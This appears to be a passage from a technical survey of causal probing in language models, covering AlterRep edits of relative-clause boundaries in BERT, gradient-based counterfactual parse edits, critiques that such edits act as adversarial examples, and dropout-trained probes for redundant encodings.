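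The proof assumes that each boundary passes through the origin, and it covers only the classifiers used to make the edit. The size of the edit scales with the original scores. An embedding almost on a boundary, with a score of 0.01, moves only to a score of 0.04 or −0.04, and one exactly on the boundary does not move.

### Training the classifiers

The training sentences contained five types of relative clause. In two, the modified noun is the object of the clause, either with *that* (*the conspiracy that the employee welcomed*) or without it (*the conspiracy the employee welcomed*). Two are passive, either with *that was* (*the conspiracy that was welcomed by the employee*) or without it (*the conspiracy welcomed by the employee*). In the fifth, the noun is the subject, as in *the employee that welcomed the conspiracy*. Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues generated 4,800 sentences of each type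 from templates and trained a separate set of eight classifiers for each type.

A classifier could score well on such data without detecting clause boundaries, for example by learning which words tend to occur in relative clauses. To prevent this, they added sentences with nearly the same words in nearly the same order but no relative clause. *Book* is inside a relative clause in *My cousin that liked the book hated movies* and outside one in *My cousin liked the book and hated movies*. Many of the "outside" examples were words from sentences that contained a relative clause, such as *cousin* in the first sentence, so a classifier could not rely only on detecting that a sentence had one.

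All the training verbs were in the past tense, and most English verbs have the same past-tense form for singular and plural subjects. For example, *liked* goes with both *cousin* and *cousins*. The classifiers were therefore unlikely to learn verb agreement itself, although one of the passive types includes *was*, which does show number.

Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues set the number of INLP rounds to eight in advance, instead of continuing until new classifiers failed. Eight directions are about 1% of the dimensions in BERT-base, the 12-layer model that most of the erasure experiments used.

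### The effect on *is* and *are*

For each test sentence, Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues hid the verb and edited the embedding at the gap, in one layer at a time. They used 1,750 sentences per construction and only the verbs *is* and *are*, both of which are very common. The outcome was the probability of error,

$$P(\text{error}) = \frac{P(\text{wrong verb})}{P(\text{wrong verb}) + P(\text{right verb})}.$$

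If the correct verb is *is*, and BERT gives *is* a probability of 46% and *are* 4%, the probability of error is 4/(46 + 4), or 8%. Before any edit, BERT-base's average probability of error on sentences with an attractor was also 8%, and it gave the correct verb the higher probability in 95% of them.

Applying the "inside" edit to the middle layers (5 to 8) raised the probability of error. The largest increase was at layer 7, where the average rose by 14 percentage points to about 22%. This is the change that grammar predicts, and it is hard to explain unless BERT uses something like clause membership to choose the verb.

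The change is also partial, since BERT still favored the right verb on average. If only clause membership at the gap mattered, and the edit had fully reversed it, BERT should have preferred the wrong verb about as strongly as it had preferred the right one. The edit may have been incomplete, or BERT may have relied on other cues. The layers after the edit can also use the unedited embeddings of *skater* and the other words. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

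The "outside" edit lowered the probability of error by at most 2 points, at layer 6, and the error bars before and after the edit overlapped. There was little room for improvement because BERT had already encoded most of the verbs correctly. Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues therefore looked separately at the sentences where BERT had preferred the wrong verb. In these sentences, the edit lowered the probability of error by up to 16 points, again at layer 6. At best, it switched BERT's preference to the right verb in 30% of them.

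This second result needs slightly more caution than the first. In sentences that BERT gets wrong, the probability of error starts above 50%, so general damage that made BERT less certain could also lower that probability. The same damage would raise it in sentences that BERT gets right, so the controls matter for both results.

### Random directions, harmless nouns and other clause types

The first control repeated the procedure with ten sets of eight random directions in place of the trained ones. Some of these edits changed the probability of error very slightly, but not in the predicted pattern, so editing eight arbitrary directions is not enough to produce the effect. However, the random edits may have been smaller than the original ones, because AlterRep moves an embedding in proportion to its scores, and those scores may be smaller along random directions than along trained ones.

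The other controls do not have this weakness, because they use the trained directions on sentences where clause membership should not matter:

- *The officers that love the skaters ___ nice* has a relative clause but no attractor.
- *The officer ___ nice* has no embedded clause.
- *The bankers knew the officer ___ nice* has an embedded clause that is not a relative clause.

None of the sentences showed a significant change in the probability of error. The last sentence is the most informative because its two nouns differ in number. If BERT marked all embedded clauses the same way, an edit that moved the verb out of the clause should have made the verb agree with *bankers*. The absence of an effect suggests that the eight directions are specific to relative clauses, or at least do not cover every kind of embedding.

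Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues also trained the classifiers on one type of relative clause and tested the edit on the others. A classifier trained on *the conspiracy that the employee welcomed* might have learned to recognize a noun followed by *that*, which would not help with clauses that lack *that*. The edit changed errors in the same way across types, but by less than when the training and test types matched. They conclude that BERT has a partly shared representation of relative-clause boundaries and others specific to particular structures.

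### Every layer encodes the boundary

In BERT-base, linear probes classified words as inside or outside a relative clause with over 90% accuracy at every contextual layer, for all five clause types. Editing the relative-clause information changed the predicted verb as expected from grammar only when the edit was made in layers 5 to 8. The probing results alone gave no reason to single out those layers.

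The same pattern appeared in the other models at different depths. The table lists the layers where the edit had the predicted effect and did so more strongly than edits along random directions.

| Model | Number of layers | Layers with the predicted effect |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 24 | 12–17 |
| BERT-base | 12 | 5–8 |
| BERT-medium | 8 | 4–5 |
| BERT-small | 4 | 2 |
| BERT-mini | 4 | 3 |
| BERT-tiny | 2 | none |

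The evidence from the four smallest models is weaker. Random directions disturbed these models more than they disturbed BERT-base, and in the layers listed for the smaller models, the effect was an increase in errors after the "inside" edit.

A pilot experiment in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) shows a similar difference between what a model encodes and what it uses, but in a much smaller model. This two-layer model was trained only on agreement sentences from a template and got over 99% of them right. Probes could decode hierarchical information that the model did not need for the task, whereas blocking a single attention link between subject and verb reduced accuracy to about 50% in three of four training runs.

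For BERT, the positive result is stronger than the negative one. Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues warn that AlterRep finds its directions with linear classifiers, while the layers that process the edited embedding are nonlinear. Those layers may transform the edit in ways that a linear analysis does not predict, so the lack of change in the verb may be a false negative.

The risk probably differs between early and late layers. After an early edit, BERT has many layers left to recompute where the clause ends from the rest of the sentence, much as it rebuilt parts of speech after INLP had erased them. In the last layers, it may have already determined the verb's number, so clause membership would no longer matter. Together, these possibilities would explain why the effect peaks in the middle layers, but the experiment does not test them. Canby and colleagues later found, in a study of number,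 that AlterRep was the most reliable of their methods only in layers 10 to 12, so a different kind of edit might reveal more in the early and middle layers than AlterRep did.

### Varying the number of classifiers

Using eight classifiers was a compromise between completeness and selectivity, since later INLP directions tend to be less closely related to relative clauses. After 768 rounds, the directions would span the whole embedding space, leaving nothing for AlterRep to preserve.

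Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues repeated the experiment with different numbers of classifiers and found the same general pattern. The "inside" edit still increased errors in sentences with an attractor, and the "outside" edit still reduced errors in sentences that BERT had originally got wrong. Even with 32 or 64 classifiers, editing the contextual layers had no effect on simple sentences or on sentences like *The bankers knew the officer ___ nice*.

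In these control sentences, editing changed the verb only when it was applied to the initial word vectors, before any layer had added context, and only with 32 or 64 classifiers. Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues suggest that those vectors may contain spurious information that BERT uses for agreement, but they did not investigate this.

The main result does not depend on using exactly eight classifiers. If BERT had kept other usable copies of clause membership outside those eight directions, adding more classifiers should have clearly strengthened the effect, but there was no sign of a different trend. This is only weak evidence against such copies, because INLP can miss nonlinear ones and each added direction also makes the edit larger.

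The test also doesn't show whether a single probe would have been enough, because all the directions came from INLP. A natural comparison would be an AlterRep-style edit along the line between the two class means, which is the only direction that linear erasure would need to remove. If this edit raised errors as much as the eight classifiers did, the extra classifiers would have been needed only because of the directions INLP found.

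The size of the edit, $\alpha$, caused more problems than the number of classifiers. Results were similar across most values of $\alpha$, but at $\alpha = 8$, and to a lesser degree at 6, the "inside" edit also increased errors in the control sentences, though much less than in sentences with an attractor. A likely reason is that large edits produce embeddings unlike any that BERT normally processes. If so, some of the errors occur because the embedding is unusual, not because of the change in relative-clause membership.

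### Relative clauses or modifiers in general

The experimenters labelled what the eight directions mark *relative clause*, but later work on next-word models gives some reason to doubt that label. In *The secretaries near the cars*, the prepositional phrase *near the cars* is not a clause, but like a relative clause it modifies the subject and puts another noun before the verb.

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, studied both structures in Pythia-70M, a very small model that predicts the next word. They trained sparse autoencoders, which break an embedding down into a few active features that people can often interpret, and then looked for the features with the largest effect on the verb. In sentences with a relative clause, one route through the model detected the subject's number and directly promoted matching verbs. Another used features that detect the boundaries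 of modifying phrases to carry the subject's number to the end of the clause.

This result, from a different method and a different kind of model, supports the idea that models use clause boundaries for agreement. But the boundary features responded to both relative clauses and prepositional phrases, and the model handled the two structures in mostly the same way. The circuit that Marks and colleagues interpreted by hand also accounts for only about a fifth of the model's performance on the task.

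Larger models show similar sharing. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) describes a circuit in Pythia-1b that carries number from subject to verb. It consists of 18 neurons and one attention head (a component that moves information between word positions). Yao and colleagues found it using only sentences with prepositional phrases, such as *The keys to the cabinet*. When they replaced the circuit's activity with that from a sentence whose subject had the opposite number, the model's verb preference moved 83% as far as changing the subject itself would have moved it. The figure was 89% for clauses like *that love the skater* and 80% for clauses like *that the officers love*.

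However, the circuit carries the subject's number and does not find the subject. Clause boundaries should matter when the model finds the subject, so a model could use the same circuit to carry number in both structures and still identify the subject differently in each.

Other evidence also suggests that relative clauses are somewhat distinct. In *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025) compared relative clauses with questions and other constructions in which a phrase appears away from its usual position, like *what* in *I wonder what the lion ate*. In Pythia models with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters, they trained edits along a single direction to make the model expect a missing object. Edits trained on some constructions worked on others, and much better than on control sentences for subject-verb agreement.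 Relative clauses and embedded questions benefited noticeably less from this transfer than the other constructions. The edits targeted the missing object rather than the clause boundary, but the result resembles BERT's mixture of shared and specific representations.

AlterRep's controls did not include prepositional phrases. Applying the "inside" edit to *The skater near the officers ___ happy* would be a simple test of what the eight directions mark. If they are specific to relative clauses, the edit should not weaken BERT's preference for *is*. If they mark any phrase that modifies the subject, *are* should become more likely, as it does after *the officers love*.

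## Editing a sentence's parse through one structural probe

AlterRep uses several linear classifiers to change a property with two values. *What if This Modified That?* (Tucker, Qian and Levy, 2021), published the same year, edits the parse of a whole sentence through a single structural probe, which predicts distances or depths in a parse tree. The edits shifted BERT's predictions for a hidden word in the grammatically expected direction, but they had no consistent effect on a version of BERT trained to answer questions.

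### Moving embeddings until the probe reports a new parse

Researchers train a probe by adjusting its weights until its output matches the correct parse. Tucker and colleagues instead kept the trained probe fixed, chose a different parse, and adjusted the embeddings until the probe's output matched that parse.

Let $z$ stand for a sentence's embeddings after layer $k$, $f$ for the probe, $s'$ for the chosen parse and $L$ for the probe's loss. The edited embeddings $z'$ start out equal to $z$, and each update moves them a small step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest:

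$$z' \leftarrow z' - \eta\, \nabla_{z'} L\big(f(z'),\, s'\big).$$

The step size is $\eta$. Once the loss stops falling, the model's remaining layers run on $z'$ as usual. Tucker and colleagues call $z'$ a counterfactual embedding because it should represent what $z$ would have been under the other parse.

For a distance probe, these updates push pairs of words apart or pull them together. Suppose the probe compares embeddings directly, without a matrix $B$, and two words sit at $(0,0)$ and $(1,0)$. Their squared distance is 1, and the chosen parse puts them three edges apart. With $\eta = 0.05$, each update moves both words outward and widens the gap between them by 20%. After three updates, the squared distance has gone from 1 to 1.44, 2.07 and then 2.99, which nearly matches the chosen parse. In a real sentence, every pair of words contributes to each update.

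The experiments used Adam, a common variant of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each entry of the vector. Each edit stopped after 5,000 updates in a row without improvement, though a limit of 50 gave similar results. Each edit took less than a minute.

Besides using a different number of probes, AlterRep edits only the embedding at the gap, whereas the gradient method edits the embeddings of the whole sentence, so later layers can't recover the original parse from another word's embedding. The gradient method also works with any differentiable probe. For a single linear classifier, the gradient always points along the same vector $w$, so the edit moves the embedding along a straight line. For a nonlinear probe, the gradient's direction depends on the current embedding, so the path can curve.

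Researchers have used the same idea outside language. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) trained a model to predict moves in the board game Othello and edited its activations with repeated gradient steps until a nonlinear probe decoded a board with one tile changed. It then tested whether the model's predicted moves fit the new board. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) replaced the gradient steps with a single vector addition, using directions from a linear probe.

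### Sentences with two valid parses

Most sentences have only one sensible parse. If an edit imposed a wrong parse and BERT's predictions changed, it would be hard to say what the new predictions should be. Tucker and colleagues therefore chose sentences with two valid parses, such as *The woman saw the boy and the dog ___ falling*.

If the hidden word is *were*, the woman saw that the boy and the dog were both falling. If it is *was*, the sentence joins two statements, that the woman saw the boy and that the dog was falling. The words around the gap fit both readings equally well, so only the parse determines the verb.

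The two parses imply different distances. The distances in the table are based on the assumptions that the hidden verb heads its clause, as *was* did in the chef sentence, and that *boy* heads the phrase *the boy and the dog*.

| Pair of words | Distance in the *were* parse | Distance in the *was* parse |
|---|---|---|
| *boy* and *dog* | 1 | 3 |
| *boy* and hidden verb | 1 | 2 |
| *dog* and hidden verb | 2 | 1 |
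| *saw* and *boy* | 2 | 1 |

To impose the *was* parse, the edit has to move *boy* and *dog* apart and move *dog* closer to the gap. These targets don't specify singular or plural. If *was* then becomes more likely, BERT's later layers must have used the new structure to predict the verb's form, unless the edit changed number by accident.

Ambiguous sentences also provide a good control. Each sentence gets two edits from the same probe, one toward each parse, and general damage from editing is unlikely to shift the model's verb predictions in opposite directions.

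### Two models, four probes and four test suites

Tucker and colleagues used a 24-layer BERT-large for the masked-word experiments. For question answering, they used a BERT model fine-tuned on SQuAD, a dataset of questions whose answers are stretches of a given text. For each word in the text, this model outputs the probability that the answer starts there and the probability that it ends there.

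They trained four probes on every layer of both models, using 5,000 sentences from the Penn Treebank, a collection of newspaper text with human-made parse trees. Two were Hewitt and Manning's linear depth and distance probes. The other two were neural networks that predicted distances, one with two layers and one with three. A deeper version of the depth probe behaved much like the linear one, so they left it out of the main results.

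| Test suite | Task | Sentences | Example | What the parse decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination | masked word | 243 | *The woman saw the boy and the dog ___ falling.* | *were* or *was* |
| NP/Z | masked word | 60 | *When the dog scratched the vet ___ ran.* | an adverb (*immediately*) or a noun or pronoun (*she*) |
| Relative clause | question answering | 192 | *The tall men and poor women who were corrupt paid the politician. Who was corrupt?* | men and women, or only the women |
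| NP/VP | question answering | 144 | *The girl saw the boy with the telescope. Who had the telescope?* | the girl or the boy |

In the NP/Z suite, *the vet* can be read as the object of *scratched* (a noun phrase, or NP), or *scratched* can be read as having no object (zero, or Z). Psycholinguists have long used this ambiguity to study how people read, and 24 of the suite's 60 sentences come from an earlier such study. Eisape, Gangireddy and colleagues later used the ambiguity to edit parses in GPT-2 in *Probing for Incremental Parse States in Autoregressive Language Models* (2022).

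For the masked-word suites, Tucker and colleagues compared the probabilities of candidate words: *was*, *is*, *were*, *are* and *as* for coordination, and 18 words for NP/Z. They rescaled these probabilities to add up to 1 and measured the share going to plural words or to adverbs. Rescaling focuses the test on the choice that the parse should decide, but it hides any drop in the candidates' total probability. The plural share could rise even if an edit made all five coordination candidates very unlikely. The question-answering results needed no rescaling because the model rarely gave more than 1% probability to a starting word outside the two relevant noun phrases.

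They tested each effect with a one-sided Wilcoxon signed-rank test, using a threshold of p < 0.01. For each sentence, the test takes the difference between two conditions, such as the plural share after each of the two edits. It then ranks the differences by size and checks whether those in the predicted direction have a higher total rank than the others. The test assumes that the sentences are independent, which is doubtful here because all 243 coordination sentences come from one template with five slots and three choices for each slot.

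### Distance edits changed the hidden word

Edits through the distance probes shifted BERT's predictions in the grammatically expected direction in both masked-word suites. Edits through the three-layer probe had a significant effect at some layers.

| Comparison | Coordination (plural words) | NP/Z (adverbs) |
|---|---|---|
| Edit toward this reading versus edit toward the other | 4–21 | 5–19 |
| Edit toward this reading versus no edit | 6–14, among others | 4–13 |

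In one NP/Z sentence, BERT predicted *it* or *they* before editing. An edit at layer 5 toward the adverb parse made words like *suddenly* more likely, while an edit toward the noun parse favored nouns and pronouns. Tucker and colleagues also rebuilt parse trees from the edited embeddings and confirmed that the trees had the intended structure.

Comparing an edit with no edit is a stricter test than comparing the two edits with each other. In layers 14 to 19 of the NP/Z suite, the adverb edit still produced more adverbs than the noun edit did, but not significantly more than the original embeddings. Any edit in those layers may also make adverbs somewhat less likely, which would cancel the gain.

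Even so, Tucker and colleagues' edits work in a wide range of layers, while AlterRep had its predicted effect only in layers 12 to 17 of a 24-layer BERT. Tucker and colleagues' edits may work in more layers because they change every word, because the probe is nonlinear, or because parses and clause boundaries are different properties. The two experiments differ in all three respects, so we can't tell from them which explanation is right.

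Edits through the depth probe had no consistent effect, although the probe predicted depths well. Tucker and colleagues inferred that BERT uses a representation of syntax based on distance, not depth. The test sentences suggest a less interesting explanation. In the coordination example, the depths of *boy* and *dog* each change by only one between the two parses, and the hidden verb's depth doesn't change at all. Depths also don't fully determine the structure. In the *was* parse, *boy* and the hidden verb both have depth 1 and *dog* has depth 2, so *dog* could depend on either of them. Even an edit that gets every depth right may therefore not give BERT enough information to distinguish the parses.

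*When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?* (Tucker, Eisape and colleagues, 2022) found the same contrast between standard distance and depth probes in the smaller BERT, but got clear effects from depth with a different probe design. The 2021 result for depth was therefore probably at least partly a false negative.

Among the distance probes, edits through those with two or three layers changed the model's predictions more than edits through the linear one. Tucker and colleagues took this as evidence against the advice to keep probes simple. It is better evidence than accuracy alone, because a complex probe can score well by learning the task itself, and there is no obvious reason why edits through such a probe would move the language model's predictions in the right direction.

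A stronger effect doesn't show that the deeper probe reads the embeddings the way BERT does. The method doesn't limit the size of an edit, and a deeper probe may simply lead to larger edits. Adding layers may also stop helping at some point. Tucker, Kuhl and colleagues (2022), in *Probe-Based Interventions for Modifying Agent Behavior*, edited an image classifier through probes that distinguish animals from vehicles. Edits through a two-layer probe helped the classifier much more than edits through a linear one, but adding a third layer gave a smaller benefit.

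### No consistent effect on question answering

All four probes also performed well on the question-answering model's embeddings, which shows that these encoded syntax too, and the edits again produced the intended trees. But the edits did not change the answers consistently with any probe. Even with the three-layer distance probe, the answers depended more on which layer was edited than on which parse was imposed. If the model had used the parse, imposing one parse of the telescope sentence should have made *the girl* a more likely answer, and imposing the other should have made *the boy* more likely.

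Tucker and colleagues were inconsistent about how much to conclude. Their strongest claim was that the model "simply did not use such structure in downstream predictions." In the next sentence, they said that the results suggest this but "admittedly cannot definitely prove" it. In their conclusion, they said only that they found no evidence that the model uses the syntactic information the probes use, which is the claim the experiment supports.

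They argued for the bolder reading on the grounds that the method had worked on masked words, so it was probably not at fault. They also pointed to earlier work in which fine-tuning on specific tasks made models' representations of language less like those of humans. A model trained to find answers in a passage might well do so without using much syntax.

The masked-word experiments are an imperfect positive control, though. They used different ambiguities, so they don't show that the probes can edit the attachment of *with the telescope* or *who were corrupt* in any model. Answering a question is also a different task from filling in a masked word. In *The man fought the woman with the knife*, a model can answer who had the knife based on what usually happens in fights, and this might hide a weak effect of the parse.

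As with any single-probe edit, the probe and the model may also have been using different copies of the parse. *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?* showed that this mattered by reversing the negative result with probes designed to cover redundant copies.

*Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025) summarizes the 2021 results as predictable effects that were not robust across models or probes. That summary is fair, but differences across probes need a different explanation from differences across models. When two probes give different results for the same model, at least one of them must be missing something or damaging the representation.

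### Gradient edits as adversarial attacks

In image recognition, an adversarial example is a picture altered slightly, often imperceptibly, so that a classifier mislabels it. People usually make one by following the gradient of the classifier's loss. Tucker and colleagues similarly follow the gradient of a probe's loss, so their edits might exploit quirks of the probe without changing the language model's own representation of syntax.

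Tucker and colleagues gave three replies on this point. First, they look for embeddings that change the language model's output as well as the probe's. Second, their edits move an embedding from one valid parse to another, whereas an attack on an image classifier pushes the classifier toward a wrong answer. Third, an edit that changes only the probe's output is still informative, because it shows that the probe and the model rely on different things.

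Edits toward the two parses had different effects on masked-word predictions, in the direction grammar predicts. This is stronger evidence against the adversarial explanation than the validity of the parses, because an arbitrary flaw in the probe would be unlikely to produce this pattern in two test suites and across more than a dozen layers. A parse can be valid even when the edited embeddings are unlike anything BERT would produce for a sentence with that parse.

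For question answering, the last reply weakens the conclusion that the model ignores syntax. If an edit that changes the probe's parse but not the model's answer reveals a mismatch between probe and model, then a null result is at least as much about the probe as about the model, so it isn't good evidence for that conclusion.

Davies, Jiang and Zhai (2023), in *Competence-Based Analysis of Language Models*, objected to the size of the edits. They describe the 2021 method as equivalent to a targeted attack without constraints, which may damage the embedding indiscriminately. Their own version sets a limit $\epsilon$ on how much any entry of the embedding $h$ can change. In its simplest form it takes a single step,

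$$h' = h - \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_h L\big),$$

so every entry with a nonzero gradient moves by exactly $\epsilon$. They settled on $\epsilon = 0.1$ for BERT and a similar model, RoBERTa. At 0.3, even random changes did considerable damage, while smaller limits changed too few predictions to be useful.

The objection is weaker for structural probes than for classifiers. A classifier's loss can keep falling as an embedding moves further past the boundary, whereas a distance probe's loss rises again if the embedding overshoots its target. But the target constrains only the part of the embedding that the probe measures, and the embedding could move a long way before reaching it.

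Tests with independent probes provide some evidence that edits change more than the output of the probe used to make them. When Canby and colleagues made size-limited gradient edits to grammatical number in BERT, their validation probes usually detected the new value too, though the edits also disturbed other information, especially in the last layer. In the image classifier, edits toward the correct category, animal or vehicle, raised accuracy from about 51% to 53% even with a linear probe. That gain is small, but pure adversarial noise should not raise accuracy at all.

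The most worrying evidence comes from models whose workings are better understood. Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023), in *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing*, trained a one-layer model to compute the remainder when $a^2 - b^2$ is divided by 113. The model could have used $a^2$ and $b^2$, or multiplied $a+b$ by $a-b$. Results from several methods indicated that it used the squares. Erasing $a^2$ with LEACE cut accuracy from 100% to 1.8%, and swapping in parts of the embeddings from other inputs produced the expected new answer at least 98% of the time.

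Gradient edits changed the probe's reading of $a^2$ in 100% of cases but produced the expected answer in only 1%, about the rate of random guessing. Anyone relying on these edits alone would have wrongly concluded that the model did not use $a^2$.

Lepori and colleagues showed the opposite danger in a second experiment. They trained a model on two tasks, each of which needed two of three intermediate variables. Editing the variable a task didn't need should have left the answer unchanged, but the original answer survived in only about 2% of cases, whichever variable they edited, and the correct new answer appeared in at most 3%. They concluded that the edits acted more as adversarial examples for the probe than as meaningful changes to the model's input.

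These results don't carry over directly to BERT. Lepori and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.1, a thousand times the 0.0001 in the 2021 experiments, so their edits may have been far more destructive. Their test was also harder to pass, because it required one exact answer out of many, while the masked-word test required only a shift from one group of words to another. Still, the results show that an edit can completely change a probe's output without changing the variable the model uses, and the question-answering result fits that pattern.

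A positive result can also mislead. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many kinds of intervention push a model's internal vectors outside their natural range. It constructed synthetic cases in which such vectors activate hidden pathways and produce the behavior the researcher expected. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) adds that researchers have no ground truth in a real network about which successful interventions worked for the right reason.

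The masked-word experiment therefore shows that BERT's later layers respond sensibly to parse distances introduced by an edit. It is less certain that they rely on those distances when processing an unedited sentence. Adding commas would allow a partial check. *When the dog scratched, the vet ___ ran* permits only the adverb parse, and *When the dog scratched the vet, ___ ran* permits only the noun parse, but neither reveals the hidden word. If the edits are realistic, they should move the embeddings of the ambiguous sentence toward those of the matching version with a comma.

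## Redundant encodings and probes trained with dropout

*When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?* argues that the 2021 null result on question answering could be a false negative, because edits made with the probe could have changed one copy of the parse while the model used another. Tucker and colleagues trained probes with dropout, which pushes a probe to use every copy it can read. With these probes, a question-answering BERT responded to edits of the parse, but two other BERT models still did not.

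### Two copies of one number

Let $y$ stand for the parse, with $y = 1$ for one reading of a sentence and $y = -1$ for the other. Suppose the embedding is just $(y, y)$, so a sentence with the first reading has the embedding $(1, 1)$. Suppose also that the model's later layers use only the first number.

If two features both equal $y$, a linear probe with weights $(w_1, w_2)$ predicts $w_1 y + w_2 y$, which equals $y$ whenever the weights add up to 1. Accuracy therefore can't distinguish between the weights $(0, 1)$, $(1, 0)$ and $(0.5, 0.5)$. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) makes the general point that many probes reach the same accuracy along different directions, and that finding out which one the model uses requires intervening on those directions.

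Suppose training gives the probe weights $(0, 1)$. A gradient edit that makes this probe predict $-1$ changes the embedding from $(1, 1)$ to $(1, -1)$. The model uses the first coordinate, which is still 1, so its output doesn't change, and the researcher records a false negative.

Training linear classifiers in sequence avoids the problem. After INLP projects out the second number, the embedding is $(y, 0)$, and a new classifier has to use the first number. Editing the embedding using both classifiers changes both copies.

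With two identical copies, the failure is less likely than the example makes it look. If both weights start at zero, gradient descent raises them together and stops at $(0.5, 0.5)$, so an edit using those weights changes both numbers. Training ends at $(0, 1)$ only if the second weight starts one unit above the first. But copies in a real network are unlikely to be identical. If the first number contains a little random noise and the second contains none, $(0, 1)$ is the only best solution, wherever training starts. A probe will tend to favor the cleaner copy, but the model may not do the same.

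A model may also use both copies. Suppose it outputs the answer for the first reading whenever at least one of the two numbers is positive. Changing $(1, 1)$ to $(1, -1)$ then has no effect, even though the model uses the number that changed. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses this problem as causal overdetermination, where two causes are each sufficient, so removing one doesn't change the outcome. Editing one copy at a time would miss the effect here, so a researcher has to change both at once.

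### One probe in place of many

One remedy would be to train many probes, each with a different part of the embedding set to zero. Probes given only one of the two copies would have to use that copy. Together, the probes would cover every entry that carries information about the parse.

Dropout approximates this mixture with a single probe. During training, a dropout layer sets a random subset of the probe's inputs to zero, choosing a new subset for every batch. Researchers switch dropout off when they edit embeddings. Tucker and colleagues had introduced the idea earlier in 2022, in *Probe-Based Interventions for Modifying Agent Behavior*, as a replacement for "a suite of classifiers".

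In the example, 40% dropout keeps each number with probability 0.6, which gives four cases when $y = 1$:

| Numbers kept | Probability | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| both | 0.36 | $(1 - w_1 - w_2)^2$ |
| first only | 0.24 | $(1 - w_1)^2$ |
| second only | 0.24 | $(1 - w_2)^2$ |
| neither | 0.16 | $1$ |

The expected loss is the sum of the errors weighted by their probabilities. For the weights $(0, 1)$ it is 0.40, because this probe has nothing to go on when dropout removes the second number. Setting the derivatives with respect to $w_1$ and $w_2$ to zero gives

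$$w_1 + 0.6\,w_2 = 1, \qquad 0.6\,w_1 + w_2 = 1.$$

The only solution is $(0.625, 0.625)$, with an expected loss of 0.25. To make this probe predict $-1$, gradient descent lowers both numbers by the same amount, from $(1, 1)$ to $(-0.8, -0.8)$. The model now reads $-0.8$ instead of 1, so its output changes. Many implementations of dropout also scale up the inputs they keep, in which case the weights are still equal, at 0.375 each.

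Dropout also helps when one copy is noisier. If the first copy has noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, the best weights are $(0, 1)$ without dropout and about $(0.45, 0.73)$ with 40% dropout.

Tucker and colleagues reason that if a probe uses every informative entry, it also uses the entries the model uses, so an edit through the probe should change the model's output. But the edit may change those entries too little to have that effect. Suppose the second copy is ten times larger, so that the embedding is $(y, 10y)$, and the model uses the larger copy. With 40% dropout, the probe's weights are 0.625 and 0.0625. Plain gradient descent then takes the embedding from $(1, 10)$ to about $(-2.6, 9.6)$, where the probe predicts $-1$ but the entry the model uses has barely changed.

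The effect of dropout also depends on how the embedding arranges its information. Dropout masks individual entries, while a property may lie along a direction that mixes many of them. Suppose an embedding holds the sum and the difference of the two copies instead of the copies themselves. Since the copies are equal, the embedding is $(2y, 0)$. The second entry is always zero, so the probe can give it any weight, with or without dropout. The second copy equals half the sum minus half the difference, so the probe can again read only the second copy by using weights of $(0.5, -0.5)$, which are as good as any. INLP doesn't have this weakness, because the change of coordinates is a rotation apart from scale, and INLP's directions rotate with the embeddings.

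Dropout therefore makes it more likely that an edit will reach the copy the model uses, but doesn't ensure it. How much it helps with BERT has to be measured.

### Measuring redundancy in BERT

To find out whether BERT's embeddings are redundant at all, Tucker and colleagues took the 768 numbers $Z$ that BERT-base holds for a word after layer 4 and split them into the first 384, $Z_1$, and the last 384, $Z_2$. They then estimated how much information each part carries about the word's depth $D$ in the parse tree. Their measure of redundancy amounts to

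$$R = I(Z_1; D) + I(Z_2; D) - I(Z; D).$$

If $R$ is positive, the halves must share some of their information about depth. In the two-number example, with both readings equally likely, each number alone carries as much information as the pair, 0.69 nats, which is the information in a fair coin toss. $R$ is therefore also 0.69 nats.

These are the estimates for three versions of BERT, in nats. The inference model judges whether one sentence follows from another.

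| Model | First half | Second half | Whole | $R$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masked-word | 2.2 | 2.6 | 2.7 | 2.1 |
| Question answering | 2.7 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.7 |
| Inference | 2.3 | 2.7 | 2.8 | 2.2 |

On these figures, the first half adds at most 0.1 nats to what the second half provides. All standard deviations over five trials were below 0.2.

The estimates come from a method called MINE, which Belghazi, Baratin and colleagues (2018), in *Mutual Information Neural Estimation*, introduced. It trains a small network $T$ to give high scores to real pairs of embedding and depth and low scores to shuffled pairs. For any such network,

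$$I(Z; D) \ \ge\ \mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}[T] - \log \mathbb{E}_{\text{shuffled}}\big[e^{T}\big],$$

and training pushes the right-hand side up toward the true value. (The formula in Tucker and colleagues' appendix omits the logarithm, probably by mistake.)

Each estimate is meant to be a lower bound, but $R$ adds two of them and subtracts a third, so $R$ is not itself a bound. For the masked-word model, the information in the two halves adds up to at least 4.8 nats if their bounds hold, but 2.7 nats is only a lower bound on the information in the whole embedding. If the whole embedding carried 4.8 nats, the halves might share no information.

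Errors in learned estimates of mutual information could look just like redundancy. Song and Ermon (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators*, tested MINE and similar estimators on two independent images, each paired with its own top rows. The mutual information for two images should be twice that for one, but when the top rows covered much of the image, the two estimates were about the same, as if the second image added no information. *MIST* (2025) introduced a newer learned estimator and found that it was also unreliable on this test.

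*Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (McAllester and Stratos, 2018) notes that an embedding can't carry more information about a discrete variable than that variable's entropy. With $k$ possible depths, the entropy is at most $\ln k$, so the whole embedding could carry 4.8 nats only if there were at least 122 different depths, all about equally common. Parse trees of English sentences are much shallower than that. If the estimates for the halves are roughly right, the halves must carry some of the same information.

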